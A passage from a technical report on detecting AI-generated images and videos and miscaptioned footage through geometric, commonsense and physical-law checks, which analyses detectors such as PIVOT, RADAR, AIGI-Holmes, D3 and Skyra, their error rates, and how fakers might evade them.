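Sarkar and colleagues argue that it was, based on Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a classifier's output. In one generated room, the highlight fell on a coffee table whose shadow runs the wrong way. Other highlights are less convincing. The supplement describes one shadow problem as "difficult to check but plausible", and several of the supposed errors are cars or pedestrians whose shadows point in different directions, which is not an error in itself. The paper's background section lists "circles appearing as ellipses or squares as trapezoids" as signs of bad perspective, although round plates and square tabletops look like this in correct perspective when seen at an angle.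 None of the three classifiers explicitly uses these signs.

The best evidence against this reading comes from one generator, DeepFloyd IF. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky images barely beat chance on DeepFloyd's. If they had learned the rules of perspective, that would mean DeepFloyd's images mostly follow them. But classifiers trained on DeepFloyd images detected DeepFloyd reliably and did poorly on other generators. Each generator may make its own kind of geometric mistake, but a checker that applied the rules of perspective would catch all of them, so these classifiers had probably learned something narrower.

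Image generators can have geometric habits that are physically possible. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four recent open generators and trained classifiers to identify which one had made each image. A classifier given only an estimated depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is, identified the right generator 87.72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier given only the outlines of objects was right 59.50% of the time. The four generators differ in depth range and apparent focal length, and one of them, Qwen-Image, tends to draw its main object larger than the others do, much as a photographer who liked to stand close would.

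Peng and colleagues compared generators with each other, and a classifier that separates generators from cameras might rely on different features. Still, their result shows that a classifier can score highly using geometry alone even if the geometry contains no errors. Texture could also affect the score, because the models that estimate depth, shadows or perspective work from the pixels, and small quirks in their estimates could carry traces of texture into a classifier meant to use only geometry. Peng and colleagues found that texture alone was almost enough to identify the generator.

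The photographs matter as well as the generators. Sarkar and colleagues' street scenes came from two driving datasets, so a classifier could do well by recognising the view from a car. The supplement includes a test with 500 indoor and 500 outdoor photographs from elsewhere, dated between May 2023 and March 2024, and images generated from their captions. These are the scores of the Kandinsky-trained classifiers:

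| Generator and scene | Shadows | Perspective field | Line segments | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, indoor | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| PixArt-α, indoor | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepFloyd IF, indoor | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, outdoor | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| PixArt-α, outdoor | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| DeepFloyd IF, outdoor | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

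The outdoor scores are weak, and the pixel classifier beat all three geometric classifiers in every row of the table. Both the photographs and the generators differ from those in training, and the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the low scores. The results suggest that an artefact detector would have been the better choice here, with geometric checks used for the images it misses.

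The paper's subtitle says that generative models don't know projective geometry "for now", and the newest generators in the paper date from 2023. Some of the faults persisted after that. *ControlVP* (2025) is a tool for repairing vanishing points, which models such as Stable Diffusion often get wrong in pictures of buildings.

Shadows seem to have improved. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tested FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, by having it add the missing shadow to a scene. Three people who didn't know the right answer judged which of three directions the new shadow fell in. The direction was correct in 85.9% of scenes, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. A check on rough direction could therefore flag at most about one in seven of these images, and some of those may be the judges' mistakes, since any two judges agreed only 88.9% of the time. An exact geometric construction could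 catch more, because a shadow that falls in roughly the right direction may still not line up with the light source. The paper is mainly about checking images, and proposes using what image generators have learned about shadows to help models that interpret images, which lack that knowledge.

*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) sets a task that could help settle what a classifier has learned. Given an image, a model must decide whether it is physically consistent, name the violated constraint, draw a box around the affected region and explain the problem. The constraints cover shadows, reflections, support and contact, how surfaces respond to light, and which object is in front of which. A model that relies on common patterns of composition might judge an image's consistency correctly, but it would have trouble locating the violation.

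### Einstein's smartphone

The picture of Einstein with a smartphone could have flawless perspective and shadows. Detecting the problem requires knowing that Einstein died before smartphones existed. WHOOPS! (Guetta et al., 2023) is a set of images like this one, which designers deliberately made with public image generators. The usual test pairs 102 strange images with 102 normal ones, and the task is to classify each image as strange or normal. Three human annotators, deciding by majority vote, got 92% right.

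Multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input, tend to misdescribe strange pictures. *Don't Fight Hallucinations, Use Them* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that uses this weakness. If a model describes the same picture several times, some descriptions may be true and others may describe what would normally be there, and the two kinds will contradict each other.

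In the first of the method's three steps, a multimodal model with about 7.6 billion parameters writes five short, varied statements about the image, which the paper calls atomic facts. For a normal picture of a camel, all five describe a camel standing on sand. For a camel with two heads, one statement mentions "the camel", another "the camels", and a third describes the image as digitally manipulated.

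Second, a small language model compares the statements in pairs. For each pair it estimates how likely the first statement is to imply the second (e) and how likely it is to contradict it (k). The pair's score is

1.75e − 2k,

and the method adds up the scores for both orders of the pair. If e is 0.1 and k is 0.8 in both orders, the total is −2.85. The team chose the two weights on part of the data.

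Third, the method combines the ten totals into one score for the image. Using the lowest total lets a single misjudged pair decide the score, and its accuracy was only 63.73%. Sorting the totals into two clusters and averaging the lower one raised accuracy to 72.55%. Asking the same multimodal model directly whether each picture was unusual gave 52.45%, barely better than guessing.

This is an unusual plausibility check, because no step compares the picture with a stated rule about the world. The method only assumes that true descriptions of one scene should be consistent. The statements that a man is Einstein and that he is holding a smartphone don't contradict each other unless the model comparing them knows that Einstein died before smartphones existed. The method works when the describing model makes a mistake, so a better describing model might make it worse. Some of its success also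 comes simply from the describing model's word choice. That model sometimes used words such as "digital" or "rendering" for odd images, and when it did, the method called the image odd 76% of the time.

The same group's next version, *Through the Looking Glass* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025), trains a small classifier instead of comparing pairs. A text encoder turns each statement into a vector, and the classifier learns how much weight to give each one before it estimates the probability that the image is odd. For a picture of a man vacuuming a beach, the statement about the man on the beach got a score of 2.38, and the statement that the vacuum cleaner is silver got −0.25. A moderator could read the highest-scoring statement to see what might be wrong with the image, whereas Vera gives only a number.

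The team also built a larger set, WEIRD, with 824 images. GPT-4o wrote pairs of captions for normal and strange scenes, DALL-E 3 generated the images, and people removed the failures.

| Checker | WHOOPS! | WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 82.22% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 79.90% | 81.64% |
| Contradictions between statements | 72.55% | n/a |
| Through the Looking Glass | 73.54% | 87.57% |

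On WHOOPS! the two methods differ by about two images out of 204, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o got about 13 more images right than either method. On WEIRD the trained classifier beat the human annotators, which is surprising because the task is to judge what people find strange. The classifier may have learned how GPT-4o writes odd captions as well as what makes a scene odd. When trained on WHOOPS! and tested on WEIRD, it was 83.05% accurate, about the same as the annotators.

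Neither score is a detection rate for fabricated images. In WEIRD, DALL-E 3 generated the normal pictures too, so a checker with a perfect score would pass half of a set that is entirely AI-generated.

### Naming the fault

An accuracy score also doesn't show whether the checker identified the actual fault. *RADAR* (2025) has a multimodal model draw a box around whatever violates common sense and explain why. The team generated images from 2,000 ordinary captions with three versions of Stable Diffusion, kept the 358 images with obvious faults, such as a man with three hands, and marked each fault with a box and a sentence. They then trained a multimodal model on some of these marked images, along with ordinary photographs.

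RADAR uses ChatGPT, which can't see the picture, as a second check. The multimodal model writes a detailed description, and ChatGPT looks for anything unrealistic in it. This improved the boxes and the explanations by more than ten percentage points, but it failed on extra limbs. A typical description of a tennis player with too many legs mentions his yellow shirt and his sport but not his legs, so ChatGPT has no error to find.

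RADAR scored an AUC of 0.814 at telling the faulty images from photographs, compared with 0.784 for the better of two artefact detectors. The test favoured RADAR because every fake in it had an obvious fault. Only about 18% of the fakes in the original batch did, and RADAR can't recognise a generated image without one, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. If it did no better than chance on the other 82%, its AUC for the whole batch would be about 0.56.

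Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) separated faults into more kinds in *AIGI-Holmes*. They used specialised models to find images with suspect faces, bodies, lettering or geometry. The models for geometry included Sarkar and colleagues' classifiers. They also added images from prompts that tend to produce physically implausible scenes. Large multimodal models then explained the faults. For the images from these prompts, the models answered separate questions about mechanics, optics, thermodynamics, chemistry, physics in general and common sense. Asking about one domain at a time directs a model to a particular kind of problem, and the answer shows a reader which rule to check.

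These questions served to label training data, and each began by stating that the image was AI-generated. A model that is told the answer is likely to produce a reason for it. The finished system shows this danger when it rejects a picture of a lit candle in a jar because a candle in a sealed jar would use up its oxygen and go out. The candle would burn for a while first, so a real photograph could show it lit.

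AIGI-Holmes correctly classified 99.2% of images in a test on ten generators it had not seen in training. This accuracy should not be credited to its knowledge of mechanics and optics, because two artefact detectors supply part of its input and vote on its verdict. Without the detectors' training and votes, accuracy was 90.1%. A rival detector that gives no explanations reached 97.0% on the same test. On Chameleon, a harder set, AIGI-Holmes scored 0.759. Its explanations may still help a person review a verdict, as long as they are not taken as the reason for it.

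### Odd photographs, deliberate art and fakes without faults

Genuine photographs are often strange. RADAR's examples of violations include a penguin walking in a desert and a man riding a horse on a football field. But Humboldt penguins nest along the desert coast of Peru and Chile, and the Denver Broncos, an American football team, have long had a rider gallop across the field when they score. RADAR's test used a random sample of photographs of everyday scenes, so its results are weak evidence of how often RADAR would flag strange but genuine ones. People share pictures because they are striking, so the false-positive rate is probably higher on a news feed than in a laboratory.

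Geometric checks are more reliable here, but they can still mislead. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, list warped perspective as a sign of a generated image but note that a fish-eye lens also warps perspective in real photographs. They also ran one of the largest tests of how well people can tell the two apart. In its main phase, more than 37,000 visitors to a website judged 450 generated images and 149 photographs. The visitors recognised 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs, so they wrongly called 26% of the photographs fake. A human "fake" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that an image is generated by about 3, far less than Vera's flag did on ChatGPT's errors. If 2% of the images on a platform were fabricated, about 6% of "fake" verdicts would be right.

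A checker can correctly find that an image shows something impossible and still be wrong to call it fabricated content, because the image may be art. WHOOPS! contains images deliberately designed to break the rules. A poster of Einstein with a smartphone is fabricated content only if someone presents it as a photograph, and none of these checkers examines the caption or setting that would show this. The pictures that break common sense most blatantly are also the least likely to fool anyone. The fake image of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket, which spread widely in March 2023, showed something unusual for a pope but possible.

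Many generated images contain no violation that anyone can find. Kamali and colleagues sorted visible flaws into five types and annotated the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of viewers had recognised as AI-made, allowing several flaws per image. They also used GPT-3.5 to sort the comments in which participants explained their suspicions.

| Type of flaw | Example | Share of annotated images | Share of comments |
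|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | a backpack strap that merges into a jacket | 58.7% | 21% |
| Anatomical | an extra finger | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic | waxy skin | 39.0% | 30% |
| Physical | a reflection that faces the wrong way | 9.2% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | a swimsuit at a funeral | 5.5% | 4% |

People look at hands and faces first. They mention functional flaws, such as objects that couldn't work, much less often than those flaws occur, and they need time to see them. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points for images with functional flaws, compared with 11 for anatomical and stylistic flaws. An automated check for functional flaws would therefore add more to human judgement than another check for extra fingers.

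Shadows, reflections or perspective were visibly wrong in only 20 of the 218 images. A check for such visible errors would catch few of the images where help is most needed. The true share of images with geometric errors may be higher, since the annotators worked by eye and people can miss a vanishing point that is well out of place. Sarkar and colleagues' scores suggest that there are more errors to find, but it isn't clear how many, because their classifiers may respond to habits of composition.

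Someone who wants to deceive can avoid these checks without a better generator, by making many images and keeping the most convincing. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images and chose 450 that didn't look fake at first glance. They later generated at least 11 new images from each of 39 of the prompts, without selecting any. The chosen images were harder to recognise as fake than 84% of the new ones. Someone who can run a check themselves can automate the selection. If a check flags 60% of a generator's images at random, the chance that it flags every image in a batch of 12 is about 0.2%. Even a check that flags 90% would let at least one through in 72% of batches.

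Some prompts produce flaws more consistently than others. A prompt for a family photograph of an astronaut with her husband and two toddlers repeatedly gave images that were easy to recognise as generated, while a prompt for a plain portrait of a woman on a university's staff gave convincing ones. Someone faking an image can choose the simpler scene. People recognised portraits least often of all the generated images, and a face in front of a blurred background has hardly any straight lines or cast shadows for a geometric check to measure.

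## Video and sound: testing depicted events against physical laws with PIVOT

A portrait with a blurred background gives a geometric check very little to measure, but a video of a bouncing ball gives it much more, because the laws of motion limit where the ball can be in each frame, given where it was before. Forensic researchers used these limits long before anyone could generate a realistic video from a prompt. Conotter, O'Brien and Farid (2012), in *Exposing Digital Forgeries in Ballistic Motion*, modelled the three-dimensional path of an object in free flight, worked out how that path would look to the camera, and used the result to detect implausible paths.

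Their check covers one kind of motion, so someone first has to notice that a clip shows it. *PIVOT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. Its system selects the physical laws that apply to a clip, tests those it has measurements for, and lists any violations beside its verdict.

### From a clip to a verdict

PIVOT works in four steps. In the first, two general multimodal models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each describe the clip's objects, actions and camera movements. They are not asked whether the clip is real.

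In the second step, specialised programs measure the picture and the sound. One program finds each object and follows its outline through the frames, and another estimates how the camera moves and how far away each pixel is. PIVOT combines the centre of an object's outline with its median distance to get a position in metres. It then calculates velocity from the change in position between frames, and acceleration from the change in velocity. One sound detector identifies recognisable sounds, such as a knock. Another detects sudden rises of at least 6 decibels over the preceding 120 milliseconds, because the click of a small impact is often too short to identify.

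All of these measurements use the same timeline. In one generated clip, the gap between a ball and a table shrinks from 9.3 cm at 458 milliseconds to 0.4 cm at 542, then widens to 8.3 cm at 667. In a genuine clip, an impact should be audible between 0.5 and 0.6 seconds.

In the third step, GPT-5.5 chooses about three laws to test. Each law has to be relevant to the event and testable with PIVOT's measurements. When one ball hits another, for example, conservation of momentum is relevant, but a full test needs the balls' masses, which PIVOT doesn't estimate. GPT-5.5 sees the descriptions and the names of the available measurements but not their values, which prevents it from choosing a law just because the measured values violate it. For each law, it writes down the relation to check and the conditions under which that relation wouldn't apply.

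In the last step, GPT-5.5 compares the measurements with each law and marks the law as supported, violated or uncertain in each stretch of the clip. It then labels the whole clip real or fake. The team runs this step three times and takes the majority label. Voting corrects occasional slips by the model, but it can't correct a bad measurement, because all three runs use the same numbers.

No formula converts the violations into a verdict, so GPT-5.5 judges where the threshold lies. The team tells it to treat mild deviations as uncertain or minor. It can rate compliance with an individual law as uncertain, but it must call the clip real or fake even if the measurements are inconclusive for every law.

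### A ball that bounces higher each time

The main example in *PIVOT* is a generated clip of a bouncing ball. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the clip as real, partly because the ball's path and shadow looked plausible and the sounds seemed to match the picture. PIVOT found that the rebound height increased from 0.64 m on the fourth rebound to 0.75 m on the sixth. The time between impact sounds also increased, from 533 milliseconds for the third interval to 631 milliseconds for the fifth.

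A ball that nobody touches loses energy at every impact. Physicists describe the loss with the coefficient of restitution, ε, which is the ball's speed just after an impact divided by its speed just before. *Modeling the bounce of a gas-filled ball* (2022) explains that ε is at least 0 and always below 1. The height of a rebound depends on the square of the speed, so each rebound reaches ε² times the height of the last. A ball takes √(2h/g) to fall from a height h and just as long to rise to it, so the time between two impacts is

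T = 2√(2h/g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Each interval is therefore ε times as long as the one before.

Real balls follow these rules closely. In *Listening to the coefficient of restitution and the gravitational acceleration*, Aguiar and Laudares dropped a superball onto stone from 79.4 cm and recorded the impacts with a computer's microphone. The intervals between impacts shrank steadily, with an ε of 0.9544, and the formula gave a g of 9.82 m/s². If the ball in the generated clip had the same ε, its rebound heights would have fallen from 0.64 m to 0.53 m, and the intervals from 533 to 486 milliseconds. The measured heights instead correspond to an ε of about 1.04, and the measured intervals to an ε of about 1.09.

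The heights and intervals are also inconsistent. By the formula, a ball that rises 0.64 m stays in the air for 0.72 seconds, which is longer than any of these intervals. An interval of 631 milliseconds corresponds to a rebound of 0.49 m. Either the ball falls faster than it would under gravity, or PIVOT overestimated the heights by at least 30%.

A measurement error seems more likely, because generated balls tend to fall too slowly. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave video generators a picture of a ball in mid-air and had them continue it. At the clips' normal speed, the balls' average acceleration ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s² across five generators, at most about a quarter of the Earth's gravity.

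### How an error in scale can look like broken physics

A single camera doesn't record distance, so PIVOT has to estimate depth before it can convert pixels to metres. If the estimated depth is 30% too large, every height will be 30% too large.

A scale error that stays the same throughout the clip doesn't change the ranking of the rebounds by height, because it scales them all equally. PIVOT therefore mostly tests order, timing and trends, and doesn't require the measured acceleration to equal 9.81 m/s². Acceleration is even harder to measure than height. At 24 frames per second, a random error of 1 cm in each position produces a typical error of about 14 m/s² in the raw acceleration, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity. PIVOT smooths its values, but smoothing blurs the sudden changes at an impact.

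An error in estimated distance that changes during a clip can look like a violation of physical law. If a ball drifts from 1.5 m to 1.28 m from the camera while the estimate stays at 1.5 m, its later bounces will look 17% higher than they are, so two rebounds of 0.64 m would measure 0.64 m and 0.75 m. When Zheng and colleagues tested their depth estimates on simulated videos with known distances, the average error on objects was 18.8%, after a correction that reduced it from 45.0%. The errors within one clip are probably similar, which makes a false trend less likely than that figure suggests. And if the ball was losing height like the superball, the error would have to make its later rebound look 41% higher than it was to produce these measurements. Still, the heights alone are rather weak evidence of a violation.

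The sound is better evidence, because its timing doesn't depend on depth. The intervals grew by 98 milliseconds, almost ten times the 10-millisecond step of the detector for sudden noises. If PIVOT had missed an impact, it would have merged two intervals into one of about a second. But the interval can also grow without breaking physical laws, if the ball falls off a table onto the floor or a hand pushes it down. The constraint holds only for a ball left alone on one level surface, and PIVOT has to establish that from the two descriptions and the measurements.

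Some tests avoid the problem of scale altogether. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also had the generators drop two balls side by side from different heights, h₁ and h₂. If the balls land after times t₁ and t₂, then

t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂.

The strength of gravity, the scale of the scene, the focal length and the frame rate all cancel out in this test. Most of the generators failed it too, so a wrong scale or slow playback can't fully explain their slow falls.

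The same ratio applies to two bounces of one ball. In PIVOT's example, the intervals grew by 18%, so the heights should have grown by 40%, but the measured heights grew by 17%. If the two sets of figures describe the same bounces, no single error in scale can explain the difference.

### Results on 1,464 clips

To test PIVOT, the team built a benchmark of 1,464 short clips showing nine types of event, such as coins dropping onto a table and carts running down a ramp. Of these, 513 are genuine, 456 come from Google's generator Veo 3.1 Fast and 495 come from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Each generator received the first frame of a genuine clip and a description of the event, then produced the rest of the video with sound, so a detector can't do well by recognising the kinds of scene that generators tend to produce. The numbers of clips differ because the generators' safety filters blocked some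 requests, for example when the first frame showed a face.

The team reports that, on a test set of 293 clips, PIVOT correctly classified 70.30% when the fakes came from Seedance and 72.16% when they came from Veo. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly whether each clip was real, scored 53.96% and 57.22%. Calling every clip real would have scored 51% and 53%.

Accuracy doesn't show how many genuine clips a detector flags. *PIVOT* also reports F1, however, and the two figures together are enough to work out the errors. F1 depends on the number of fakes caught, C, and the total number of errors, E:

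F1 = 2C / (2C + E).

The following counts are calculated from the paper's figures, and the percentages fit a test set of 103 genuine clips, 99 Seedance fakes and 91 Veo fakes. On the 202 genuine and Seedance clips, an accuracy of 70.30% means 60 errors. An F1 of 64.29% then means that PIVOT caught 54 fakes and missed 45, so the other 15 errors were genuine clips that it flagged as fake. The same calculation for Veo gives 52 of 91 fakes caught and 15 genuine clips flagged. The number of genuine clips flagged should be the same in both results, because the genuine clips are the same.

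PIVOT caught 106 of the 190 generated clips (56%) and wrongly flagged 15 of the 103 genuine ones (15%). Gemini caught 142 fakes but also flagged 64 genuine clips. GPT-5.5, which saw only sampled frames and no sound, flagged no genuine clips but caught only 6 fakes.

Removing parts of PIVOT's measurement system reduced its accuracy. By the same calculation, without the improved outlines and depth estimates, PIVOT flagged 29 genuine clips instead of 15 and caught 96 fakes instead of 106. Without the detector for sudden noises, it flagged 26 genuine clips and caught 104 fakes. Poor measurement mostly produces false flags, since a ball appears to land silently when PIVOT misses the sound of its impact.

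### Success depends on what can be measured

The paper also breaks the results down by type of event. It can use all 1,464 clips for this because PIVOT didn't learn from any of them. The counts below are calculated the same way from the published accuracy and F1 scores, and they match the counts the paper gives for coins and slingshots.

| Event | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Seedance clips caught | Veo clips caught |
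|---|---|---|---|
| Ball or block going down a slope | 0 of 56 | 32 of 56 | 33 of 55 |
| Cart going down a ramp | 0 of 59 | 24 of 59 | 24 of 59 |
| Slingshot | 3 of 45 | 10 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Two balls colliding | 4 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Coin dropping | 5 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 13 of 22 |
| Person dribbling a basketball | 27 of 104 | 51 of 86 | 44 of 52 |
| Catapult | 4 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
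| Ball bouncing | 44 of 122 | 88 of 122 | 77 of 122 |
| Balloon deflating | 30 of 51 | 28 of 51 | 25 of 51 |

PIVOT does best on slopes, with an accuracy of 78.57% for Seedance and 80.18% for Veo. A sliding block stays in view for many frames, so its path is easy to measure. Across the slopes and ramps, PIVOT didn't flag any of the 115 genuine clips. A flag on a slope or ramp clip is therefore strong evidence that the clip is generated, although a false-positive rate of 2% or 3% could still produce no flags in a sample of this size.

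PIVOT does slightly worse than a coin toss on balloons, with accuracies of 48.04% and 45.10%. A deflating balloon changes shape gradually and makes a continuous noise, so the picture and sound have no sharp moment to compare. Small mistakes in the balloon's outline also matter a lot because PIVOT measures the outline itself.

Bouncing balls, the subject of the paper's main example, have the second-highest false-positive rate, 36%. This may be because each bounce adds several things to check. If each check had a 4% chance of wrongly failing a genuine clip, and one failure were enough to flag it, a genuine clip with 11 independent checks would be flagged 36% of the time. The balls are also small and fast, and the moment of contact may fall between two frames.

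PIVOT's success depends as much on the generator as on the event. In Veo's clips of dropped coins, PIVOT often detected a loud impact before or after the coin visibly landed, or when the coin had almost stopped moving. Seedance usually matched the first impact to its sound and made later ones fade plausibly, and PIVOT flagged only 3 of its 26 coin clips. PIVOT also flagged 5 of the 26 genuine clips, so a flag is weak evidence that a coin clip is genuine rather than made by Seedance.

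### What a flag from PIVOT is worth

The table also shows that PIVOT flagged 117 of 513 genuine clips (23%) across the whole benchmark, compared with 15% in the test set. Its detection rate was 56% in both. The difference in false alarms may be due to chance, but the larger sample is probably the better guide. Based on that sample, accuracy is about 65% for Seedance and 69% for Veo.

These rates go into the base-rate formula to give the share of flags that are right:

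| Checker and clips | 2% of clips fabricated | 50% of clips fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| PIVOT, test set | 7% | 79% |
| PIVOT, whole benchmark | 5% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro asked directly, test set | 2% | 55% |

If a platform ran PIVOT on 10,000 clips, 2% of them fabricated, and it performed as it did on the test set, it would flag 112 clips correctly and about 1,430 wrongly. If half the clips were fabricated, most flags would be right, but about a third of the clips that passed would still be fabricated. PIVOT is therefore better suited to clips that someone already has reason to doubt.

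Cost supports the same conclusion. Each clip takes seven calls to commercial models and about 160,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. PIVOT's list of violations is also more useful when a person will read it, because a moderator can, for example, listen for an impact at 1.33 seconds and judge whether it really is too loud.

Real posts would probably be harder for PIVOT than the benchmark. The team staged most of the genuine clips as short, controlled events. The only genuine clips from YouTube, TikTok and Reddit were 14 of catapults, which are weak evidence of how PIVOT would perform on a news feed.

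### One statistic for every clip

Two earlier detectors are inspired by physics but apply the same calculation to every video. *D3* (Zheng, Suo and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that acceleration is the change of a change. It samples up to two seconds of video at 8 frames per second and turns each frame into a vector with an existing vision model. It then measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring vectors and takes the differences between successive distances. The score is the standard deviation of those differences. Genuine videos tend to vary more irregularly than generated ones, so a low score suggests a fake.

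D3 needs no training on generated videos and processes 1,000 clips in 56 seconds. On GenVideo, a large benchmark of clips from older generators, its average precision was 98.46%, where 100% means every fake ranks above every genuine video. It failed on clips from Text2Video-Zero, scoring 45.11%, because that generator's frames fit together so badly that its videos are as irregular as real ones.

As that failure shows, the distance between two vectors measures only how much the picture changed, not the direction or cause of the change. A ball that rises higher after every bounce breaks a law of physics without making the video any smoother. By this report's definitions, D3 is closer to an artefact detector than to a plausibility check. He, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe another limit of short samples in *MotionPhys*. They found that generated videos stay plausible over a few consecutive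 frames but go wrong over a complete action, so their detector follows the motion from beginning to end.

NSG-VD, which Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection*, borrows from the physics of fluids. It treats the probability of a video frame as something that flows over time, and computes a ratio for each frame:

g = ∇ log p / (−∂ log p/∂t + λ).

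The numerator describes how the frame's probability, p, would change if its pixels changed slightly, and the denominator describes how p changes over time. The small constant λ prevents division by zero. An image-generation model supplies the estimates, and the method flags a video if its ratios differ too much from those of a reference set of real videos.

This formula is based on the law of conservation of probability, which Zhang and colleagues note is true of any probability that changes over time, so a generated video can't break it. NSG-VD detects that a video differs from the reference set, which could happen because the video is generated or because it comes from a different camera or website. In the team's own tests on ten generators, NSG-VD averaged 91.46% accuracy.

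On PIVOT's benchmark, both detectors did much worse. These counts again come from the published accuracy and F1 scores:

| Checker | Genuine clips flagged, of 103 | Generated clips caught, of 190 | A flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by | A pass multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIVOT | 15 | 106 | 3.8 | 0.52 |
| D3 | 9 | 71 | 4.3 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 64 | 142 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
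| NSG-VD | 20 | 32 | 0.9 | 1.03 |

NSG-VD's verdicts were uninformative here. D3's flags were about as informative as PIVOT's, and the small difference between them could be chance. PIVOT's advantage is that it caught more fakes, but D3 might also have caught more with a less strict threshold, though it would have wrongly flagged more genuine clips. The team set D3's threshold so that it would flag a fixed share of the genuine clips in a separate set.

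The earlier high scores may partly reflect the older benchmark, GenVideo. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *VidGuard-R1* that many of its genuine videos last more than 10 seconds, while the generated ones usually last less than 4. They attribute their own detector's accuracy of over 96% on GenVideo to such differences. D3 looks at no more than two seconds of video, so length alone can't explain its score, but the genuine and generated videos also differ in content and amount of motion.

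### Looking for visible flaws

Other detectors are multimodal models trained to find flaws that a person could see. For *Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared generated videos with genuine counterparts, labelled each flaw with its type and time, and drew a box around it. The flaws include physical and logical errors, such as an object that vanishes or an effect without a cause, and poor picture quality, such as odd textures. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on these labels, then rewarded it for correct verdicts. They added an extra penalty for calling a genuine video fake, an error that one wrongly identified flaw is enough to cause. Without that penalty, the model caught 99% of the generated videos, but its accuracy fell to 76%. If the test had equal numbers of genuine and generated videos, it called nearly half of the genuine ones fake.

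Skyra reached 91.02% accuracy on the team's own benchmark, which includes clips from OpenAI's Sora 2. NSG-VD got 49.65% on the same benchmark because it called nearly every video fake, the opposite of what it did on PIVOT's clips. On GenVideo, Skyra's accuracy was 71.78% and rose to 91.00% only after further training on 2,200 of that benchmark's videos.

Compression is a problem for Skyra too. When the team compressed the test videos, the detection rate stayed at about 88%, but accuracy fell to 80.80%. If each test had equal numbers of genuine and generated videos, the false-positive rate rose from about 6% to 27%. The 27% rate is more relevant to social media platforms, because they compress nearly all uploads.

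Skyra also uses too few frames of a clip to test events against physical laws as PIVOT does. It samples 16 frames, which are about a quarter of a second apart in a four-second clip, so a ball that lands every 533 milliseconds would appear only about twice per bounce, and probably not at its highest point. Skyra doesn't use the sound either. But it can detect a cup that passes through a table, or a person whose face changes, without measuring anything. Li and colleagues warn that its explanations may be overconfident or partly hallucinated.

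Artefact detectors don't need motion. The detector in *Video as Natural Augmentation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains on still images and one frame per clip, and averages 90.4% on four video benchmarks. The paper also found that detectors built for still images often drop to near chance on video frames, because compression and motion blur remove the fine traces they look for. PIVOT was tested on different clips, so the two methods' scores can't be compared directly. Checking a law of motion has an advantage over looking for fine traces, because compressing a video of a bouncing ball doesn't change how high the ball bounces, though it may make the height harder to measure.

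### A maker who knows the laws

Zheng and colleagues didn't test PIVOT against an adaptive adversary, but their results suggest how one might evade it. Deleting the soundtrack would remove every check that compares sound with picture, including the ones that exposed Veo's coins. Ending the clip after the first bounce would leave no second rebound to compare. Trying again might be enough, as with still images. PIVOT misses 44% of generated clips, so if its errors were independent between attempts, someone who could run it would need between two and three attempts on average to get a clip past it.

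A more skilled video maker could correct the generator. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small add-on for the generator Wan 5B on only 100 simulated clips of a falling ball. This raised the average acceleration of falling balls in its videos from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², which is still only 65% of real gravity. The improvement carried over to pairs of balls and to objects on slopes, neither of which appeared in the training clips.

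Getting past PIVOT takes even less effort with real footage and a false caption. A genuine video, such as the old storm footage relabelled as Hurricane Melissa, breaks no law of motion.

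## Place and time: does the scene fit where and when it was said to be taken?

The old storm footage in the Melissa compilations was real, and only the claim attached to it was false. A caption that names a place, a date and an hour implies how high the sun should be, whether the trees should have leaves and what the buildings should look like. Checks on place and time compare the picture with these expectations. The geometric checks on still images tested whether several shadows agree with one another, but here a single shadow is enough because a checker can compare it with the sun's position at the place and time in the caption.

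### How high the sun should be

The height of the sun follows from the latitude, the date and the hour:

sin α = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H.

- α is the solar elevation, the sun's angle above the horizon.
- φ is the latitude, counted as positive in the northern hemisphere.
- δ is the declination, the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon on that date. It runs from 23.4° in June to −23.4° in December.
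- H is the hour angle, which measures how far the sun is from its highest point of the day. It changes by 15° an hour and is 0 at solar noon.

On level ground, an upright object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan α.

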